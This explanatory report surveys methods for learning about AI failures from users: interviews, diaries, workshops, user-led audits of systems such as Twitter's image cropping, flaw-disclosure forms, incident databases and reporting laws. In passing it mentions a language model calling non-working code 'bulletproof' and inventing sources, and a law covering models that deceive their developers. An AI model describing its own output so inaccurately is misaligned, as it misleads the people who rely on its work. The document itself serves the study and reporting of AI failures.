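3. Collect the incidents, usually in interviews, after trying out the questions on a few people. In Woolsey's own study of friendship, the phrase "your best friend" irritated men who had no single best friend, so she changed it to "close friend".
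4. Sort the incidents into categories. Woolsey calls this the most difficult and frustrating part, and admits that it is subjective.
5. Report the categories at a level of detail that suits their use. An engineer needs finer ones than a hospital manager.

Researchers decide when to stop collecting data by counting incidents rather than people. They can stop once another hundred incidents add only two or three new kinds of behaviour. Woolsey planned 80 interviews but stopped after 70 because she found so much repetition.

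Flanagan treated full, precise detail as a sign that a report is accurate, and vagueness as a warning. This test works better for reports of events than for explanations of causes. One of Maier's subjects, a psychology professor, described in detail how he got the idea of the pendulum, including a mental image of monkeys swinging from trees, but he did not mention the swinging cord. An interviewer who judged accounts by their detail would have trusted his most.

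Researchers now use the technique to study AI. For *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025), interviewers spent most of their time asking teachers about the most memorable things they had done to shape how students used AI, and made clear that they were just as interested in unsuccessful attempts. They built the conversation around real assignments and exam questions, and didn't name any AI tool until the teacher did, to avoid steering the answers. Asking for memorable events leaves out dull, frequent ones, much as flattery was left out in Mittal and colleagues' study.

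Most such interviews are semi-structured, meaning the interviewer prepares a list of topics but can follow up on anything the participant raises. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) used this format with people who build software on top of AI models. After three pilot interviews, the researchers decided to open with the broad term "AI safety", let participants say what it meant in their own work, and then steer them towards concrete technical failures if necessary. A narrower opening would have made the answers easier to compare, but the researchers would then have been defining failure for the participants.

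### Getting closer to the event

Memory matters less if the researcher is present when the failure happens. In a think-aloud session, a person says what they are looking at, expecting and trying while they do the task. The researcher mostly keeps quiet and does not ask for reasons. The method therefore relies on people knowing what they are currently paying attention to, which even Nisbett and Wilson think they do. A doctor can't talk to a researcher during a consultation, but could think aloud while reading the draft afterwards: "I'm looking for the dose... that's right... now where's the plan for stopping?"

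An interview about past experience covers only the errors people noticed. Adding a task can reveal the ones they miss, if the researcher knows where the errors are. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) combined such an interview with a task at home, in which 12 blind participants tried to identify an app's mistakes.

Saved records allow a similar comparison after the event. Alharbi and colleagues asked participants to send three examples before the interview: one where they were confident the app was right, one where they were unsure and one where they doubted it. The interviewer could then ask what a better answer would have been in each case. The researchers soon realised that this request might expose private information, so they told participants not to use identity documents, bank cards or medical information if they were making up examples for the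 study. With a note-writer, the record is itself medical information about the patient, so the doctor's consent is not enough.

A diary study collects people's accounts over days or weeks. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues began theirs with an hour-long introduction, and each participant submitted a practice entry. After every use, the app asked six questions: how satisfied the person was, how much they trusted the information, where they were, what they had wanted to know, whether they had had any problems, and whether they had anything to add. It also saved the photo and the conversation. A daily notification reminded people to take part. After two weeks, a researcher read each diary, marked entries worth discussing, and interviewed the participant for 60 to 90 minutes with the entries open in the app.

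Participants made entries after ordinary uses as well as bad ones, so the researchers could calculate an error rate. In answering the open questions, participants also described problems that they did not count as failures. One woman wrote that there were no issues, and then that "it just feels like pulling teeth to get all of the information". Comparing the diaries showed that the app refused to read out names and addresses for some people but read salary details aloud for others, an inconsistency that no single participant could have seen.

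Diaries also have gaps. Of the 551 entries, 105 lacked a completed survey. One participant made 62 entries and another made five, so the averages reflect some people's experiences more than others'. All the participants were experienced with such apps and knew that researchers would see what they did. The researchers had also asked them not to make critical decisions based on the app alone, which must have reduced the harm its errors could cause.

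Diaries can also record how a failure affected the person. Earlier research had suggested that speech recognition worked less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) studied the experience of African American users and found that the errors made them feel "othered", or treated as outsiders. A developer who only counted misheard words would have known that the product was less accurate for these users, but not that they found it insulting.

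### Prompting memory with scenarios

Scenario cards are short descriptions of failures that the interviewer hands over one at a time. They help people recognise things they would not have recalled. Mittal and colleagues made theirs from Reddit posts. A language model condensed several posts about the same kind of failure into a story of about 150 words that did not name the failure, and the researchers checked the result. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) surveyed 960 Americans using scenarios about an invented chatbot, Waso, so that opinions of ChatGPT would not affect their answers. Before the survey, eight specialists agreed on which failure each of the 24 scenarios represented.

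Cards can only prompt people to discuss what the designers put on them. The Waso scenarios left out the resources AI consumes, because these are rarely visible in a single encounter. Slow harms, such as a doctor gradually losing the habit of checking, are also hard to fit into a story about one event.

People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 of a point less serious on the five-point scale than people who only found it plausible, so severity ratings need particular care. Mittal and colleagues point out that experienced users often have a practical remedy. But all their participants still used agents, so the study missed anyone who had quit after a bad failure. One participant threw out all the agent's changes, redid the work by hand and still called the failure "slightly serious", so a developer would learn more from the hours lost than from the rating.

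### An interview with the doctor

An interviewer could combine these methods in a half-hour session with the doctor who complained about the missing schedule. The interviewer would need the note and, if the patient and the hospital agree, the recording.

| Question | Reason for asking it |
|---|---|
| "Tell me about the last note you had to correct." | It asks for one real event, and "last" discourages the doctor from picking the most dramatic. If another note comes up first, the interviewer can turn to the complaint afterwards. |
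| "What made you notice?" | A doctor who noticed by luck has probably missed other errors. |
| "Before we open it, what did you and the patient say about stopping the drug?" | The interviewer can compare the answer with the recording and judge how far to rely on the doctor's memory. |
| "Show me where you looked for the schedule." | The schedule may be in the note under another heading. |
| "What did you expect the software to do?" | The doctor may have expected it to record their words or to add a standard schedule, and these are different standards. |
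| "What did you do next, and how long did it take?" | Actions and minutes are better evidence of cost than a rating. |
| "What do you think went wrong?" | The doctor may have a useful theory. It comes after the facts so that it doesn't colour them, and an engineer can test it. |
| "Has anything on these cards happened to you? When, most recently?" | The cards prompt recognition, and asking for a date makes an automatic yes less likely. They come after free recall so as not to shape it. |
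| "What should this note have said?" | The answer is a wish, and the interviewer records it separately from the fault. |

One card could describe a fault that the product cannot produce. If several doctors say they have encountered it, the interviewer knows to discount some of the other yes answers too.

The wording matters as much as the order. Asking the doctor "Was it because you were speaking quickly?" would suggest a plausible cause, and people tend to accept plausible causes. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but when the experimenter asked about it, 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

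The patient is worth interviewing separately. If the doctor signed the note without noticing the gap, the patient may be the first to discover it, when they find they have no instructions for the next dose.

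## Workshops and audits led by users

Suppose a doctor tells an interviewer that the note-writing software "drops things when I talk fast." The interviewer has no basis for contradicting this explanation. Now suppose four more doctors from the same hospital join them. One speaks slowly but has also lost medication schedules. Another has lost them only when the patient read the schedule aloud. A third thinks schedules belong in a separate letter and doesn't consider the omission a failure. The group now has two competing explanations, how fast the doctor speaks and who reads the schedule aloud, and disagrees about what the notes should include. It can test the explanations by acting out and recording the same consultation several times, changing the speed in some recordings and the speaker in others.

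In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) watched groups do something similar with real reports. First, 23 people each spent about an hour looking for harmful bias in Google Images while thinking aloud. Then, in a two-week diary study, 22 of them submitted 160 reports of possible harm from algorithms they came across online. Finally, the researchers held four workshops with three to five participants each. Each group examined a selection of the reports, chose one and rewrote it together for someone with the power to act on it.

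The groups noticed what the reports left out. According to one report, YouTube kept recommending videos about male game developers. The group wanted to know the reporter's age, gender and search history, and whether they had used private browsing or turned on personalised advertising. The answers would help show whether YouTube made these recommendations to everyone or had tailored them to one person. In another report, a user complained that a search for "pretty ear piercings" returned only white women. One participant thought the pictures came from a single company's advertisement, in which case the search algorithm might not be to blame.

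A group's report can also hide differences among its members. The joint report on the earrings described how "we act as women", although one member of the group was non-binary. A facilitator who kept only the joint report would lose that person's view, so it is safer to collect individual opinions before the discussion. Discussion is also slow. The first group took so long to review its 11 reports that the researchers gave later groups six.

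### Preparing a workshop

Workshops can include people who are affected by a system but never operate it. In *AI Failure Cards*, Tang, Zhi and colleagues (2024) studied an algorithm that staff in an American county use to rank homeless applicants for housing. From county records, it predicts whether a person who stays homeless for another year will visit an emergency room more than four times, have a publicly funded stay in a mental health ward, or enter jail.

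The researchers recruited 11 people with experience of homelessness, eight frontline workers and service providers, and three policy advocates. They reached the first group through churches that homeless people already trusted, and met them there. Sessions lasted 96 minutes on average, and each participant received $60. Each workshop included only one kind of participant, so nobody had to criticise the system in front of the workers who assess applicants. The researchers carried selected ideas from one session to the next on cards, so the groups could respond to one another without meeting.

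For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) recruited 12 researchers from their own academic networks to discuss using language models as research assistants. *Hopeful Failure* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2026) screened 172 people, of whom 71 qualified and 10, all Black Americans, completed one of two 90-minute online workshops. All ten had used AI writing tools and had discussed them in an earlier session. None of these groups is a representative sample of the public, so the number of participants who agreed on something doesn't show how many other people would agree.

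Participants also need to understand the system well enough to criticise it. Tang and colleagues explained the housing algorithm with comic strips, because many homeless participants had difficulty reading. One set of cards showed how the algorithm reaches a score, and a second set covered failures. For the second set, two service providers who co-authored the study collected 45 real accounts of harm. The team sorted these by cause, compared them with published lists of AI failures, and identified seven recurring problems. These included poor proxies for what the county wants to know, training data that does not match the people the system scores, and no way to appeal.

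The team then rewrote the seven problems as invented stories, which protected the people behind the original accounts. In one four-panel comic, Charlie refuses mental health care because of past violence in institutions. The algorithm counts stays in a mental health ward as a sign of need, so the refusal lowers Charlie's score. After each story, the facilitator asked participants about their own experiences and what could help someone in that position. A third set of nine cards described possible remedies, because the team feared that completely free brainstorming would produce unworkable ideas and frustrate people.

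### Moving from a bad experience to a wish

Arzberger and colleagues had their 12 workshop participants, all researchers, collect the failures themselves. For two weeks before the workshop, the participants kept a diary of moments when a model's response did not fit the situation. They recorded what they had asked for, where the response went wrong, what they did about it and what the outcome was. One participant asked ChatGPT how to protect people who became distressed during a study, and received a response suggesting that excluding people in a mental health crisis would make the research less faithful to lived experience.

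At the three-hour workshop, each participant presented two entries. The facilitators asked what had happened, why it mattered and what was at stake. Each group sorted the answers into clusters, chose one problem to work on, and completed a sentence beginning "We want an LLM that lets us". The group that included the participant with the distress question wanted a model that would help them work carefully and responsibly with vulnerable people.

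Next, the participants picked pictures that showed how they wanted to work with such a model. The same participant chose one of goat herding, because a few wayward answers can undo the others. The group took verbs from the pictures, and each person used them to sketch an interface. This participant's sketch displayed the assumptions about knowledge behind the model's answer. The diary entry had been about one piece of bad advice, but the interface in the sketch would apply to any answer, and a developer could build it without deciding which advice was right.

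Basoah and colleagues asked participants to write fiction instead. The facilitator described finding glowing crystals in the Amazon that led to a future in which AI and people live in harmony. Participants then wrote three-part stories together, each contributing an introduction, a climax or a conclusion after seeing only some of what the others had written. Afterwards they discussed which technologies they liked, what seemed realistic and what matched their experience as Black Americans. Fiction can let people describe how a product might embarrass someone, even if they would struggle to specify the product itself.

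Researchers then have to condense hours of talk into findings. Tang and colleagues recorded 768 minutes of audio. At least two of them attached short labels, called codes, to passages in the transcripts and settled disagreements in weekly meetings. They grouped the resulting 345 codes into 113 themes, then nine, then three. Arzberger and colleagues coded the diaries, notes and sketches, and used the transcripts only to clarify them. This saves work and keeps the analysis close to what participants chose to write down, but it could miss an objection that someone raised aloud and nobody wrote on a note.

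### What the workshops produced

The cards about the housing algorithm drew out local knowledge that the county's data lacked. One homeless participant explained that people avoid emergency rooms because of the cost, so the number of visits understates their need. A frontline worker proposed also counting treatment by street medical teams, which already keep patient records. This proposal is almost specific enough to be a requirement for the system, because it identifies a source of data and the error it would correct. Participants also pointed out that agencies have trouble sharing data.

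Other remedies did not involve the algorithm's inputs. Some workers had written their own assessment sheet to help them challenge scores. One worker had learned not to ask people bluntly whether they were victims of domestic violence, because they often say no and only recognise the abuse later, while telling their story. Several participants doubted that the county needed a better algorithm, and one wanted more shelters, hospitals and staff.

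The 12 researchers' diaries recorded invented sources, code that the model called "bulletproof" although it did not work, and an answer about movements against slavery that drew mostly on American examples. A few participants had no failures to report. Participants proposed remedies including a world map showing where an answer's material came from, sliders for trading one value against another, and a daily limit on use. Some wanted to be free not to engage with the model, and one had no interest in learning to write better prompts. Participants often struggled to identify the value at stake in a bad answer and turn it into a working control, and several proposals stayed vague.

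Many stories from the fiction workshops centred on technology failing. In one, a student's AI assistant cooked the wrong meals and muddled the calendar, so the student turned to a paper calendar and the neighbours. In another, smart glasses could not follow another character's tone and accent. During the discussion, one participant related the glasses to people who did not understand her dialect. Other stories featured compulsory brain implants, and participants discussed consent. A developer could turn the glasses story into a test of speech recognition across dialects, though an invented story is not evidence that any product fails.

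Little of this work had a direct way to reach developers. Tang and colleagues told participants that the research team worked independently of the county, and they acknowledge that they had limited power over decisions made in private. This position exposes such projects to the charge that they lend false legitimacy to a system. Arzberger and colleagues ended with sketches, and they plan to implement some of the ideas. Basoah and colleagues suggest that developers could use the stories for brainstorming.

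### How users audited Twitter's image cropping

An audit goes further than a discussion because the auditor gives a system chosen inputs and examines its outputs. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which people noticed harmful behaviour during ordinary use and began to investigate. The best known dates from September 2020, when Twitter was using a neural network to crop pictures for previews, keeping the part people were most likely to look at.

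A Twitter user posted a screenshot of himself and a darker-skinned colleague to illustrate a problem with the video-calling software Zoom. Twitter's preview showed only the user. He suspected racial bias, but the cropping algorithm might have preferred one side of the picture. He then posted the same image with the two men's positions reversed, and the preview still showed only the user.

Another user made a long picture with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie was the reason, so a user swapped the ties, and McConnell appeared again. People then varied the background, the number of faces and the skin tones, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs. Each test ruled out one alternative explanation without requiring access to the code.

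The tests could not show how often the bias occurred, because users chose their own pictures and striking results were more likely to spread than dull ones. To estimate a rate, someone would have to assemble a large set of paired portraits in advance and report every result. But the tests were enough to get a response from Twitter, which had said it tested the system for bias before using it. The company said it would rely less on the learned model for cropping, give users more control and make previews match the published post. These planned product changes did not require a new training objective.

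Good evidence did not always draw public attention. In January 2019, a user had pointed out that the same algorithm cropped the heads off two women in a news picture but kept those of two men. Few people joined in and nothing changed. The people who started the two Twitter investigations had similar numbers of followers, and Shen and colleagues leave open why only one attracted many participants.

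Users of the hotel site Booking.com found that giving the lowest mark in every category still produced an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. They had no way to talk to each other on the site, so they tested the scoring separately and reported what they found in their reviews. A researcher later confirmed the problem in a formal audit, and the company eventually lowered the minimum to 1. Business owners on the review site Yelp suspected it of hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They had busy forums and much more publicity than the Booking.com users, but their lawsuits failed and nobody proved the claim.

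### Tools that help users gather evidence

The Twitter users could test one picture at a time, but judging a whole system this way would mean checking thousands of outputs. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built a tool called IndieLabel to reduce that work and tried it on a popular model that scores online comments for toxicity. Websites can use these scores to decide which comments to remove.

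The user starts by labelling a small number of comments according to their own judgement. IndieLabel then predicts how this user would label all the other comments in the test set. It uses collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, which predicts one person's opinions from those of people with similar tastes. Here, the other people are the raters whose individual labels helped to train the toxicity model. IndieLabel compares its predictions with the model's scores, shows topics where they differ, and lists comments that the model has probably scored wrongly. The user reads these comments and writes an audit report.

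The 17 participants, who had no technical background, found problems that formal audits had already identified and some that had received less attention. The model missed veiled hate that reinforces stigma, and it wrongly flagged slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed. A list of suspected errors rests on predicted opinions, so it is only a guide to where to look. Predictions are presumably poorer for someone whose views few raters share, and that may be the person whose perspective the developer lacks. The user's own reading of the comments is therefore an essential part of the audit.

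In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool for finding harmful patterns in the output of image generators. They designed it after watching 11 users search for such patterns and interviewing seven industry practitioners. The users often sensed that something was wrong but could not say what. The practitioners wanted to know what a user had seen, why it was harmful and to whom.

WeAudit shows the pictures generated from two prompts side by side. One participant saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the pictures for "Indian people", which were much better quality. A sidebar keeps earlier results, so users can go back to them when a later picture raises a suspicion. The report form has separate fields for the observation, the harm and what a corrected output would look like. Deng and colleagues don't expect developers to make the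 suggested correction, but describing it often makes the complaint clearer. Users can also mark a report as relevant to their own identity or to people they know.

The main study involved 45 students at an American university. After a ten-minute introduction, they spent 40 minutes auditing Stable Diffusion 2.0, then completed a survey and held a group discussion. For the next three weeks, they could comment on each other's reports in an online forum. They submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared different prompts, and tried about five sets of prompts for each report. Seventeen students posted 62 comments. Some students preferred commenting to writing reports, including one who wrote eight comments and only one report.

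Students sometimes disagreed in the comments. When one student reported biased pictures of an "angry person" and "angry women", another replied that the men and women had very similar expressions. Deng and colleagues also paid 84 people from outside the university to review the reports. On average, 80% of reviewers said they could understand why the reporter found the output harmful. A report can pass this check even if its pattern was a coincidence, because reviewers did not have to rerun the prompts.

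Coincidences are quite likely when users see only a few pictures. Suppose an image generator shows men and women equally often, and each prompt returns six pictures, each showing one person. All six people will be the same sex about 3% of the time. Someone who tries five such prompts has about a 15% chance of seeing this at least once. A user can avoid reporting a coincidence by first running the suspicious prompt several more times.

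Ten practitioners from industry, three of whom had taken part in the earlier interviews, then read the students' reports. All found them useful, and several said their teams could learn things from the reports that preference ratings would not reveal. They also worried about analysing large numbers of written answers, a problem that tools such as Deblinder address by helping developers group similar reports. The practitioners worked on other products and were imagining how they might use WeAudit, so the study gives no evidence that the reports improved an image generator.

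Some practitioners would prioritize reports that surprised other users, because surprise suggested that a problem might attract bad publicity. Deng and colleagues object that this puts the company's interests before those of the people harmed. Majority review has a related weakness. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood a report but most outside reviewers did not. The researchers suspect that the reporters belonged to groups that few of the reviewers belonged to.

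### Whether groups find what experts miss

Shen and colleagues cite a product team that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software. After release, the team learned that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. A varied group of users would plausibly have noticed this sooner, but few studies have compared the findings of users and experts.

| Study | What users' findings were compared with | Result |
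|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | Problems known from earlier formal audits | Users found known problems and some that had received less attention |
| DeVos and colleagues | Biases the research team expected in set image searches | Users usually found the expected biases and often named others |
| Shen and colleagues | Twitter's own tests and a later audit of Booking.com | Users found a bias that Twitter's tests had missed, and the audit confirmed their suspicion about Booking.com |
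| Deng and colleagues | No expert audit of the same system | The study describes what users reported and what practitioners thought of it |

The three workshop studies also describe participants' views without comparing them with an expert's findings. The seven failures that Tang and colleagues report matched a published list well, so experts already knew the general types. The participants added details of how each failure happened in one county, such as the records kept by street medical teams.

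Even the first three rows of the table don't compare users and experts fairly, because nobody gave both groups the same system and the same number of hours and then counted what each found, missed and got wrong. Shen and colleagues found their cases by searching news and social media, where investigations that found nothing are unlikely to appear. Some of their "everyday users" were also researchers. In DeVos and colleagues' diary study, only 77 of the 160 reports described a problem as both harmful and related to an algorithm, although the researchers had encouraged people to submit cases they were unsure about.

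Existing studies provide evidence that users can add to an expert audit, but much less evidence that they can replace one. No study compared a group with the same number of people working separately, so little is known about what working as a group adds. In both DeVos and colleagues' study and WeAudit, people made most of their discoveries alone, and the group then questioned, explained or extended them. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do best to let users search individually and then bring them together to examine what they found.

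### How far the facilitator decides the result

Participants may find whatever the organisers have taught them to look for, and WeAudit provides some evidence of this. One student looked at an example about "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles and immediately reported a difference between "professional" and "unprofessional" headshots. Students who viewed more examples also submitted more reports for each prompt they tried, with a correlation of 0.77. Deng and colleagues present this as a sign that examples help, but students may also have reported more because variations on a known problem are easy to find.

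In early trials for WeAudit, two people looked at only the first few examples and copied them, so WeAudit draws its examples at random from a collection of 50. After a student reports a problem about race, it favours examples about other subjects. It also shows which topics other users have neglected, and 12 of the 45 students said this had encouraged them to explore those topics. Even so, race and gender accounted for 69% of the tags students used to name affected groups.

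Tang and colleagues shared control over the content by making the cards with service providers and basing them on local accounts. But participants who recognised one of the seven failures had just read a story about it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an unprompted account. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed other failures by using the cards. Arzberger and colleagues deliberately gave participants no list of values to choose from. But they supplied pictures of buttons and sliders for the design exercise, and some of the designs included buttons and sliders.

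DeVos and colleagues included a few reports that lacked a harm, an algorithm or both, to see whether the groups would tell them apart. A workshop with doctors could do the same by including a complaint about a correct note. If the group accepted the complaint without question, the facilitator would have reason to doubt the group's other conclusions.

Participants in the fiction workshops did not always follow the prompt. Basoah and colleagues asked for a harmonious future, but people repeatedly wrote about machines breaking down. Films or the facilitator's opening may have suggested this theme. One participant remarked that films about technology usually take a negative turn, and the facilitator had begun by reminding everyone of an earlier discussion about feeling excluded by AI writing tools. The researchers later invited participants to comment on the analysis, which gave them a chance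 to correct misreadings.

None of these studies ran the same session with and without its prompts, so nobody knows how much difference the safeguards made. A developer planning several workshops could test this with little extra effort by giving failure cards to half the groups and asking the others only for their own experiences. Complaints that came up in both sets of groups would be harder to attribute to the cards.

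## Reports that users submit

Studies that use interviews and workshops end after a session or a few weeks, but people keep using the product and finding faults in it. They can report these faults at any time if somebody has set up a channel to receive the reports. If the doctor had only complained to a colleague about the missing medication schedule, nobody would have been responsible for handling the complaint.

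The main channels differ in who can use them and in what has to happen next:

| Channel | Who may file | What it records | Who reads it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and comment boxes in a product | Anyone who uses the product | A rating or a short comment, usually attached to one output | The developer, or a customer such as a hospital | Nothing, unless a contract requires it |
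| Flaw disclosure to a developer | Usually anyone, though the forms suit researchers best | Between 7 and 20 fields about the system, the flaw and the evidence | The developer's safety or security staff | Whatever the developer's own policy promises |
| Public incident database | Anyone | An event and the public sources that describe it | Editors, then the public | Editors decide whether to publish; the developer need do nothing |
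| Complaint under the EU's AI Act | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach | The suspected breach and the reasons for suspecting it | A national supervisory authority | The authority must take the complaint into account |

### Telling the developer

A thumbs-down takes one click and arrives with the output attached, so the developer knows which note the doctor disliked but not why. The doctor can give the reason in a comment box if there is time to type between patients. Developers need such reports even when they monitor their systems automatically. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The paper adds that when many people are each harmed slightly, a developer may be able to detect the harm only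 through reports from those affected.

Developers also run flaw disclosure channels, which ask for more detail. Some, called "bug bounties", pay people who find faults. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers often did not know where to send a report. Only three of the 12 channels they compared let people report anonymously. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while the form run by MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, has 53. Three of the four developer channels in the comparison accept only security vulnerabilities, so they would not accept a report about a dropped medication schedule.

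Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model and version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Of these details, most forms ask only for the model's name. Developers also seem to rarely share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw, so a person who finds a flaw in several models has to fill in several forms and may well stop after the first.

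An earlier proposal, led by Longpre in 2025, included a worksheet for disclosing flaws, a legal overview and a classification of existing methods. The new form, FLARE-AI, keeps that proposal's broad scope. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. The answers to the first two questions determine which further questions appear. Reporters must complete six fields and can complete up to 30. They can then download the report or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once.

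Longpre and colleagues designed this form after consulting 49 experts. Those who file reports wanted it to be short, while those who receive them wanted it to be thorough. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and their difficulties led to changes in the wording and options. These testers were much more used to reporting flaws than a doctor would be. Nobody has yet measured whether the form produces more reports or faster repairs.

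### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database, which the engineer Sean McGregor began in 2018, collects events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Anyone can submit an incident, and a leaderboard encourages submissions. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Most of these reports are news coverage rather than users' own accounts. The OECD's incident monitor also uses news stories, which it gathers automatically.

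*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases relying on the news miss whatever goes unreported and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Incident databases may also lack accounts from the people harmed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving children from three public databases. All the descriptions came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none included a child's own account. The researchers also expect the databases to undercount slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot.

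Counting the entries can also mislead. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the OECD's monitor can record both an ongoing story and the separate events within it, and that the AI Incident Database sometimes groups closely related events under one title. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers AI agents, rules out using its records to estimate how common failures are or to rank companies. It also withholds an entry until its editors can retrieve a supporting source. The doctor's complaint would probably never qualify, because it exists only in a developer's inbox and concerns a private medical record.

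These databases are still useful for finding examples. A developer testing a new agent can look up how others have failed and check for the same failures. McGregor had hoped that companies would contribute their own records, which would cover many failures that journalists never hear about. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he reports that this has mostly not happened, and he blames liability law. A company that writes down how its product hurt somebody may have to hand over the document if that person sues. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports instead, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". McGregor recommends that a company's lawyers turn its incidents into engineering requirements without increasing its liability. This might make products safer, but it could also keep evidence from an injured user.

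### What the law gives the public

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed any person or organisation to complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, if they have grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act. *Article 85* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the authority to take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but does not guarantee the person an investigation, a repair or compensation. The law firm Steptoe reads the provision as requiring no special interest or legal standing, so a patient's neighbour could apparently complain too. People keep any remedies they have under other laws, according to the European Commission's *Recital 170*.

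The complaint must concern a breach of the Act, and a poor medical note is not automatically a breach. Many of the duties a company could breach also do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed the timetable. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says the obligations on high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, a rejected job applicant can complain about hiring software but cannot rely on most of the rules written for it.

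The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has three complaint routes of its own, according to the trade outlet PPC Land. One is for "downstream providers", companies that build products on another company's general-purpose model. They must explain why they qualify, give reasons and sign the form, and the European Commission does not accept anonymous complaints through this route. The company that makes the note-writer might use it to complain about the supplier of its model, but the doctor could not.

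Developers must also report some failures even if nobody complains. Article 73 of the AI Act covers "serious incidents" with high-risk systems, meaning death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a provider has 15 days to notify the authorities, or ten after a death and two after a disruption of infrastructure. Like the OECD's definition of an incident, the Act's definition leaves out near misses, such as a missing schedule that the doctor noticed before signing. Because the article concerns high-risk systems, the new timetable appears to delay much of its practical effect.

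California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also directs the Office to set up a way for members of the public to report these incidents. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, a death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give large developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

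The two state laws do little for a user with an ordinary complaint, such as one about faulty notes, because they cover catastrophes. The right to complain under EU law is much broader, but the authority only has to consider the complaints it receives.

### How an official system might work

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a reporting system for AI in the United States that would work with government agencies (*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, 2025). They drew on 21 studies of reporting in public health, transport and digital security, and compared 11 existing systems. From these they chose five features to prioritise: which events to report, how to keep the rules under review, what penalties and legal protections to attach, who must report and who may, and who can see the data.

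They would start with a narrow list of severe events, because a broad list could overwhelm an agency with trivial or inconsistent reports. Developers would have to report these events, while users and companies that build on the models could report voluntarily. This follows the American system for medical devices, in which reporting is mandatory for manufacturers and voluntary for patients. The agency would revise the list regularly as the technology changed. It would also share the reports with other agencies and give researchers and the public access to anonymised data.

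The legal protections are meant to make honest reporting worthwhile. Pilots and others in aviation can report dangerous mistakes, including their own, to a scheme run by NASA. In return, they get protection from civil liability and from some penalties, such as suspension of a flying certificate. Gailmard and colleagues suggest similar protection for AI companies that report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent. This responds to the fear of lawsuits that McGregor describes. A doctor has less to fear from reporting a bad note, although one who had already signed it might hesitate.

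Gailmard and colleagues seem to disagree about scope with Longpre and colleagues, who accept every kind of flaw. Part of the difference comes from whether reporting is compulsory. An agency that can punish a company for not reporting has to specify exactly what it wants reported, while a voluntary form can be vague. An agency can also define reportable events by how serious the outcome was, without specifying the cause. The American systems for drugs and medical devices already do this, and they can detect risks that nobody had listed in advance. But a severity threshold would still exclude the doctor's near miss, which would have to be reported through a voluntary channel.

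Gailmard and colleagues would rather extend existing reporting systems than build new ones. Reports of failures in AI medical devices, for example, would go to the Food and Drug Administration. This might not help the doctor, because it is unclear whether American law treats AI note-writers as medical devices.

### Pooling reports about one system

In their framework for aggregated individual reporting, first published in 2025 and revised in June 2026, Dai and colleagues describe a channel for learning how one particular system behaves. That system is the *evaluated system*. The *affected population* consists of the people who may report on it, which can include people who never use it, such as patients or the relatives of chatbot users. The *mechanism administrator* is the organisation that collects and interprets the reports. The framework then has three components:

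1. *Individual reporting*: members of the affected population describe specific experiences with the system.
2. *Aggregation for evaluation*: the administrator combines reports over time to describe how the system behaves.
3. *Evaluation-conditional action*: certain findings lead the administrator to do something.

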